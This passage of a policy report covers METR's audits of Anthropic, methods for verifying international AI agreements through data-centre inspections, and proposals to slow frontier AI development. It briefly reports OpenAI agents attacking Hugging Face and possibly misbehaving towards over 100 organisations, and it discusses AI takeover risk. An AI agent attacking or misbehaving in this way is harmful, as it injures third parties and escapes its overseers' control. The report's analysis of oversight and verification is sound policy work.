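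Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for its technical controls, so the auditor will have little to measure the company against at first, though a good one might use the time to criticise the draft standards. The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline by the end of January without anyone outside having completed an audit.

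Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make their audits easier to compare.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer chooses its examiner under both the Accord and Anthropic's own arrangement. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 without payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

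Gyges argues that other conflicts remain. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

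METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so no single $10 million grant is now likely to decide whether it survives. It would find it harder to do without access to the frontier models it specialises in evaluating, which developers control. The embedded team also relies on Anthropic for its tools and desks. Whether that is "operational" dependence depends on how strictly one reads Anthropic's criterion.

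METR's reviews are the best available evidence of how independent it is in practice. In May, October and November 2026 it criticised Anthropic's evidence or judgement, sometimes severely, but agreed each time that the risk was low. Perhaps the risk was low each time, and METR gave specific reasons for thinking so. Outsiders will have a better test of its independence when it first concludes that Anthropic's rating is wrong.

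A large commercial auditor has more staff and is less likely to share a social circle with the people it examines, but it wants to keep its clients. The FRONTIER Act would address that incentive by licensing verifiers, though developers would still choose among them. Under a stronger rule, a public body would assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, so the auditor could give a bad report without risking its next contract.

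### What the public may read

Anthropic argues for confidentiality because some details of its safety work could help malicious actors and others, such as information about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions with the public. So far, access has conflicted with publication, as METR found in October and November.

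| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September | Company information, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI research assessment, November | A private Risk Report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |
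| Embedded team, since October | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but can require redactions in agreed categories |

According to METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

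Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research at one company could guide the others. Withholding that information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell which reason decided a particular cut. Under the embedded arrangement, Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. An independent referee for disputed cuts would make those decisions easier to trust.

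Sharing secrets with outsiders is risky even if they publish nothing. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service might still find an evaluator with 35 employees easier to break into than Anthropic, and an evaluator that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them.

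In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted parts of the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but except where the report notes otherwise, the redacted material was not important to its conclusions.

Developers have the strongest case for confidentiality when the information is something others could exploit or copy, such as security flaws and training methods. This is a stronger reason to keep such details from the public and competitors than from a government. A law could require the auditor to publish a redacted report and give the full one to officials, as long as they could keep it secure.

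### After an unfavourable finding

METR criticised the February Risk Report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one reflecting the expected changes, and recommended that people read the original. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that corrects its report after a bad review can otherwise appear never to have made the mistake.

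A weak argument in a report is easy to correct. The November finding could have been harder to address, because an early-warning threshold is meant to mark the point at which a company needs to take more care. But Anthropic sets the threshold itself, and METR has no power to declare that the company has crossed it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous Risk Report, as a developer can when it writes its own policy.

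Under the Accord, a bad finding goes to the independent committee of the board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. This is more than a formality because directors can overrule a chief executive, but they answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. None of the four layers includes a report to the government.

Suppose an embedded evaluator found that Anthropic had left a long training run unmonitored, and the company refused to stop it. METR could publish the finding, although Anthropic might require it to leave out some details. Customers, journalists and legislators could then pressure the company. If Anthropic then ended the arrangement, METR would keep its right to criticise but lose the access it needed to find out whether the run had continued.

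## Inspecting data centres under an international agreement

If the United States and China agreed to test or limit their largest training runs, each would want its own evidence that the other was complying, because it would have little reason to believe reports from the other government's auditors. Much of that evidence would have to come from data centres, because 100,000 chips and their power supply are far harder to hide than a model.

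No international body inspects AI data centres yet, but researchers have drawn up detailed plans. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, three of which put inspectors on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each method could be ready for use against a cheating government willing to spend billions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the methods could back one another up. Belfield describes an agency that could employ the inspectors.

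### From the declaration to the racks

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, organisations would confidentially declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for before any inspection. "Large" means thousands of AI chips, though a cutoff of hundreds of thousands may be more practical. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also required owners to report their clusters, but nobody visited the sites to check.

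Inspectors then compare the identifier on each chip with the declaration and with the manufacturer's record of where the chip went. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so the record for a new chip can begin at the factory. Older chips are harder to trace because millions are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

Inspectors usually need to check only a random sample of a site's chips. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. With 59 random checks, inspectors have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^59) of finding at least one chip missing. If the owner had moved only 1,000, they would need 299 checks for the same chance. This works only if the owner cannot borrow chips from another site to fill the gaps, so inspectors may have to visit several sites on the same day.

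Inspectors also need to check the building itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits civilian nuclear plants during construction to confirm that they match their designs and have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose adapting this practice to data centres, where a concealed hall could house an undeclared cluster. Inspectors would also trace the network cables, which determine how many chips can train one model together.

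Inspectors can use cameras and seals to detect changes between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose pointing cameras at the racks to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips, and having both sides monitor the gates. Each IAEA seal has a unique identifier and is visibly damaged if someone opens it.

Finally, inspectors read the site's training records and the chips' activity logs, which they can compare with electricity use and the two standard estimates of training compute. Consistent records are only modest evidence of compliance, since a government planning a secret run would forge them. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat an inspection.

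### Checking what the chips computed

Once inspectors have counted a site's chips, they still need to find out what the chips have been doing. Looking at a running server reveals almost nothing about its calculations, and an operator can quickly switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one. Inspectors therefore have to establish that the declared jobs ran as described and that no large undeclared job used the chips' remaining time.

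Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, redo the training on machines they trust, and see whether they get nearly the same model. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 intervals, and the developer invented a tenth of them to hide time spent on a secret model. Thirty checks would miss all the invented intervals only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). They would take 3 × 10^24 operations, or about 17 days on 5,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed.

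A developer might defeat this method by constructing intervals that pass the check even though its chips never did the declared work. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

Inspectors look for undeclared jobs by adding up the operations in all the declared jobs and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Power meters and other sensors outside the chips provide evidence of how much the chips could have done. Signs of an undeclared job might include declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, or chips that drew more power than those jobs needed.

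Small errors matter because the clusters are so large. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors could account for only 90% of those operations, the other 10% would be enough for a secret training run of 10^26 operations. At a site with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, 1% would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared fraction of computing. As algorithms improve, that fraction can be used to train more dangerous models.

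Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring the chips so that a site cannot easily carry out a large training run. Inspectors would confirm that the chips sit in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry the text that chips send out when answering users' questions, but training one model across several groups requires the chips to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is about 810 gigabytes. Sending it over a link carrying one megabyte per second would take more than nine days, and training requires many thousands of such exchanges.

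This arrangement uses existing equipment and exposes no code, which makes it one of the most promising options for an agreement needed soon. However, a link that slow might not carry images or video, so the operator could lose some legitimate business. Developers are also learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges. If they compressed the updates a thousandfold, each exchange would take about 14 minutes.

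Software may also be able to recognise training from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think a government could tolerate running its training 20% slower to make it look like ordinary use. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then checking later that the pattern has not changed.

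### What inspectors could do now

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to prepare, except for the last row, which comes from estimates cited by Ansari.

| Method | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Less than a year | Finding the chips already in use |
| Counting chips and checking identifiers on site | Less than a year | Permission to enter |
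| Joint monitoring of everything that passes the gates | Less than two years | Permission to stay |
| A secure processor sealed in with each AI chip | Two to three years, including production | Each side must trust that the other has not tampered with it |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to distant servers | Two to four years | Someone could extract a chip's secret key and fake its location |
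| Counters inside the chip that record its operations | 18 months to four years of development, then four more to spread | No working prototype |

Inspectors could count chips almost immediately if governments let them in, but they would struggle to prove what the chips had computed, which matters most for an agreement about training runs. Ansari finds the same problem across 20 hardware methods, where those most useful for a treaty are the least developed.

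Experts disagree about how quickly hardware can fill this gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates of what it would take to produce, at scale, hardware that rival states could rely on. They ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some evidence supports the pessimists. Baker and colleagues recall that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and a national intelligence agency has far greater resources.

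Research on verifying AI agreements is growing from a small base. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind on AI treaty verification. A May 2026 workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for research on secure processors that would monitor AI chips, about a third of the computing cost of one training run of 10^25 operations.

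### Four designs compared

| Design | Who or what does the checking | Time and cost | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspectors at data centres, chip factories and developers, supported by satellites, customs data and whistleblowers | Some methods ready, others need years of research; no price | No single method is foolproof, but a combination could cover the gaps |
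| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors first, secure hardware later | Inspections at once, most other methods after years of research; no total price | Many agreements are probably verifiable even soon, given strong political will |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers, three technical and three that rely on people | Layers that rely on people could start soon; $120 billion to replace four million insecure chips | States could eventually be confident, but could probably evade the technical layers today |
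| Belfield | An international agency that grows out of national testing institutes | Years or decades | Achievable in small steps |

Wasil and colleagues give inspectors the widest remit. At a chip factory, inspectors could estimate maximum output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. At a developer, they could review code and interview staff. But Wasil and colleagues concede that data centre visits alone would probably not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept activity logs. Inspectors could enforce a limit on cluster size more easily than a limit on model size.

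Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If nobody trusts the location a chip reports, an inspector can go and check it. This makes their plan the most useful in a sudden crisis but also the most demanding politically, because governments would have to accept foreign cameras and frequent visits when they trusted each other least.

Baker and colleagues try to reduce the dependence on any one method by combining six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect any kind of violation, from a false declaration to a hidden site, because a government that cheats will choose the violation least likely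 to be detected. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government would hide a cluster.

The value of six layers depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If they did, and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would miss only about 1.6% of violations (0.5^6). But a government able to silence whistleblowers could probably also coach its staff for interviews and keep foreign spies away from them. Those three layers might then fail together, and with the technical layers unfinished, the chance of detection today would be closer to 50%.

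If existing chips proved too insecure to monitor themselves, states would have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost at $120 billion, based on four million H100s at $30,000 each. Four million was roughly the number of data centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, so a full replacement would now cost much more. Separate sensors would avoid this expense, but a precise system might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

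Some proposals go further and call for chips designed to block forbidden jobs. This would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but a hostile government that gained control of the mechanism could switch off another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Under Belfield's proposal, national institutes would first test frontier models, then cooperate through an international network and agree on common safeguards. The proposed agency would start by monitoring whether countries follow those safeguards, and only then try out audits and inspections of the largest data centres. Belfield expects five to ten large companies to matter, so the agency could stay small.

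To persuade countries to join, Belfield would give access to advanced chips only to those that accept the agency's rules. This is a strong incentive for countries that import their chips, but a weaker one for China, which is developing its own. It gives the United States, home of the main chip designers, little reason to admit inspectors.

### What arms control suggests

States have let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret sites. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could, for example, count the warheads on a chosen missile, but they could not move freely around the base. This is an encouraging precedent for counting the chips in a data centre, which is a similarly narrow task.

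Eighteen visits a year would have been enough for a very selective AI agreement. In May 2026, four sites had the power of 500,000 H100s, so inspectors could have visited each one four times a year and kept two visits for emergencies. More than twenty sites had the power of 100,000 H100s, too many for inspectors to visit each one once a year.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement would need some ways to verify compliance that still work after a host country stops admitting inspectors.

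The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for decades because it regarded them as a cover for spying. In 1963 it joined the United States and Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of its missile sites in a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. AI negotiators might begin with limits they can check from outside and add on-site inspections when relations improve.

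Companies can block inspections too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. When negotiators tried to add one in the 1990s, the American drug industry objected that routine visits would expose trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, citing the risk to confidential business information and doubts that the visits would detect violations. AI developers have at least as much to lose, since a thief can copy a model's weights in full.

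The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful case. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, and the treaty's inspectors now visit commercial plants. They go more often to plants that handle more dangerous substances, much as an AI agency might concentrate on the largest clusters. Members can also demand inspections of each other's sites at short notice, known as challenge inspections.

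### How chips differ from fissile material

Chips are easier to control at the source than nuclear items. Belfield finds that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each item covered by the main nuclear export controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. Once chips leave that chain, however, they are harder to find, because they emit no telltale radiation and look like ordinary computers from a distance.

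A stock of chips also reveals less about its owner's intentions than a stock of highly enriched uranium, which has so few civilian uses that an unexplained quantity is suspicious in itself. The same cluster might serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. Inspectors can therefore largely verify a limit on hardware by accounting for every chip, but to verify a limit on training they must also check how the chips are used.

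The compute needed for a dangerous model also falls as algorithms improve, while the world's stock of chips grows. By contrast, the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot prevent a given capability indefinitely. Governments could use it to monitor the newest capabilities while they prepare defences, which is a more modest aim than that of the nuclear regime.

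### Protecting secrets during an inspection

A developer will not hand its model and code to a foreign government to prove that it followed the rules, and inspectors need to keep their tests secret from the developer.

Baker and colleagues propose a jointly secured room for the most sensitive checks. The inspectors supply and operate the computers inside, so they can trust the results. The host country controls the space around the room, searches everyone who leaves, and blocks radio signals. The developer's files can enter the room, but only a short, agreed answer can leave it. If each test produces a single yes or no, 1,000 tests reveal at most 1,000 bits, far too few to reconstruct the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, which take up more than six trillion bits at 16 bits each.

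For less sensitive checks, two parties can use Confidential Computing, a feature of recent AI chips. They agree on a program, each supplies encrypted data, and neither sees the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the feature is unlikely to withstand every state-level attack, so it suits cooperation between friendly governments better than a treaty between rivals. Rivals could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together.

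Inspection equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides would have to examine the designs, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a randomly chosen few to confirm that they match the designs.

Declaring a data centre's location reveals much less than allowing an inspection, although an enemy could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

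### Searching for undeclared sites

Even perfect inspections of all declared sites would miss an undeclared cluster. Satellites can detect cooling equipment and waste heat. Unusual electricity use, chip imports or payments may also point to a hidden project. A government could try to hide a cluster by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or placing it beside a power station.

Scher and Thiergart think searches for secret buildings may work if the agreement covers only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rely mainly on tracking chips, because a country might combine many of these sites for one training run. Baker and colleagues would similarly follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Tracking new chips would miss any that a country hid before the agreement began, so the first count would have to be early and fairly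 complete. Such a count is still far off, since Epoch AI's public map covered less than half of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

Inspectors can also get information from the people who work on AI systems. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Keeping so many people silent is difficult, particularly if they regularly meet inspectors in person and can claim a reward for reporting violations. But a determined government could use a small, closely watched team, which can do more as AI takes over engineering work.

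National intelligence agencies would probably supply many of the leads. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than from its own inspections. An AI agency could respond to a lead by requesting an explanation, then opening a focused investigation, and then demanding that the suspect cluster be paused. The agreement could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, so the agency would not have to prove what was inside.

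### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have accepted international inspections of its AI data centres. The United States and China have only begun to talk about the risks. Talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping on AI guardrails earlier in 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term they now prefer to AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

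The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

An incident channel is much weaker than an inspection because each government decides what to tell the other. It could still be useful later, since inspectors who found something ambiguous would need a quick way to ask for an explanation.

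An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the relevant hardware. The Next Web (2026) reports a UN panel's estimate that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. This imbalance makes terms harder to agree. All four sites with the computing power of 500,000 H100s in May 2026 were American, so a threshold at that level would have subjected only American data centres to inspection. A lower threshold would be more even-handed, but it would require more inspectors and cover more companies.

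The broadest recent proposal is Britain's "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026 and which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

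The third guardrail comes closest to inspection, but none of the four mentions data centres, chips or rights of entry. A country could probably satisfy the third by having outside auditors check its own developers. Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own law does not yet require.

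## Slowing all frontier development, compared with overseeing it

Under targeted oversight, a developer may continue until an examiner finds a problem. Supporters of a general slowdown want to act before then, because they expect tests and audits to miss some dangers and think safety researchers, security teams and legislators need more time than the current pace allows. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban on large training runs to a limit on the share of its compute that a company may use to build better models.

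### From the 2023 letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Thousands of people signed, but no leading developer paused. In September 2026 Amodei argued that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023. He said researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from such weak models, and compared the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

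Support has grown since then, including inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In an Associated Press poll from early October, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

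The most restrictive detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. It would divide new training runs into three groups:

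- above 10^24 operations, banned;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring;
- below 10^22, unrestricted.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10^24. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would therefore be of little use for a forbidden run.

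Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but developers would have to stop training most new ones, possibly for decades. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is four times the treaty's limit but well below the European threshold for extra testing. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could otherwise let developers build increasingly dangerous models without exceeding the limit.

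Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that the danger is large enough to justify these drawbacks, citing experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who shares that estimate, and doubts that better testing would lower the risk much, has good reason to consider a halt. Amodei thinks developers can learn to make AI safe as they build it, so in his view a halt would give up most of the benefits for little extra safety.

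### Amodei's speed limits

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he also wanted to limit the pace of development itself, because AI had begun to speed up AI research (recursive self-improvement) and because of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

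Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he set out five principles for American legislation. Three concern oversight (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators), and two concern speed.

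The more specific of these is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the period. The checkpoint waiting period proposed on LessWrong would keep a new model out of all ordinary work, but Amodei's would let the company sell the model or use it for safety research.

He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. He also wants US states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, according to a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That conflicts with Anthropic's draft bill, which would override state laws.

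### What Anthropic's own delay achieves

Anthropic announced two voluntary measures with the November essay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models in the first 14 days after training it.

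The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to project when AI will reach various levels of ability with and without the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic stops only the pre-training run and continues the rest of its research. The later run can then use better algorithms and data found in the meantime, so the company recovers much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true delay in capabilities is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

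The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods, if companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The second milestone is delayed more because several generations of models have to wait before AI reaches it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

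These figures agree partly because they come from one model, so they do not confirm each other. They are also medians of wide distributions. The AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown, calls its assumption that every small improvement would have to wait "generous". If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, a new pre-training run matters more and the six-week delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than three days. But Anthropic's rivals have not stopped, so that postponement would have to be far longer than estimated to give society much extra time.

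Some critics reject moderate slowing. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

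### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. This includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, and running AI agents that help with either. It also includes work that improves both safety and capability. In their example, the company cuts that share from 66% to 20%:

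| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic later used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours it took, who ran it and what data it used. AI software and human reviewers classify each job. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. An independent auditor checks the figures.

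In the AI Futures Project's blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts capabilities research compute by a factor of 3.3. If a company's total compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate at which Epoch AI found chip sales were growing, its research compute would return to its original level in about 16 months. To prevent this, a law could lower the percentage over time or set an absolute limit. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining a cap, which has an immediate effect, with a waiting period,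 which helps more once AI does most of the research.

California's SB 27 would slow all frontier development. Senator Josh Becker unveiled the bill with the state's attorney general on 7 December 2026, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. From April 2027, it would impose a cap and a waiting period on any company that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. The state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the rate of progress from July 2027.

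In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope that the bill might provide about a year of extra time, though they call this quite optimistic. Their main objection is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25 operations. A company could therefore do its research with a new, efficient model below that threshold, which might well be better than the older, larger model the waiting period would let it use. The bill would not require independent checks of companies' compute figures until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began.

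The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that nobody has formally introduced, could override SB 27 for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Mowshowitz mentions another new California bill, SB 11, that would impose an outright moratorium.

### Is targeted oversight more feasible?

Supporters of targeted oversight often compare it with a worldwide halt, which makes it look easy. A slowdown in one country is a closer rival:

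| | Targeted oversight | Research cap in one country | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties bound | About 5 to 12 companies | A similar number | All countries, and anyone training above 10^22 operations |
| Income given up | Cost of examinations and some delay | Sales of later models | Almost all new frontier models |
| What to verify | Honest declarations and sound tests | The purpose of each job | Where chips are, what they run, and what researchers study |
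| Rivals' consent | Not needed at first | Not needed at first | Essential |
| Can one country begin alone? | Yes | Yes, while its lead lasts | No |

The number of parties to be overseen is a serious problem for the treaty but hardly one for a national cap. A run of 10^22 operations costs about $12,500 at the rental price used earlier, so the treaty's monitoring would reach university groups and small companies. SB 27 would bind only firms that spend more than $1 billion on frontier research. A voluntary slowdown, however, needs every leading developer to take part. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) warn that if one major developer refuses, the world faces almost as much risk. By contrast, an audit of one company is useful even if its competitors refuse audits.

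The income at stake is harder to compare. A 30-day test or an annual audit costs a large developer little. Dean and Larsen's plan would more than double the compute available to customers, so a company short of chips might earn more at first. It would lose income later because better models would reach the market late or not at all. Investors do not seem to have feared a large loss from Anthropic's measures. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

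Slower development might make up some of the lost time by avoiding accidents. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. The company also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved towards them. A steadier pace would not have prevented all of these problems, but comparing a slowdown with uninterrupted progress at full speed would exaggerate the delay it causes.

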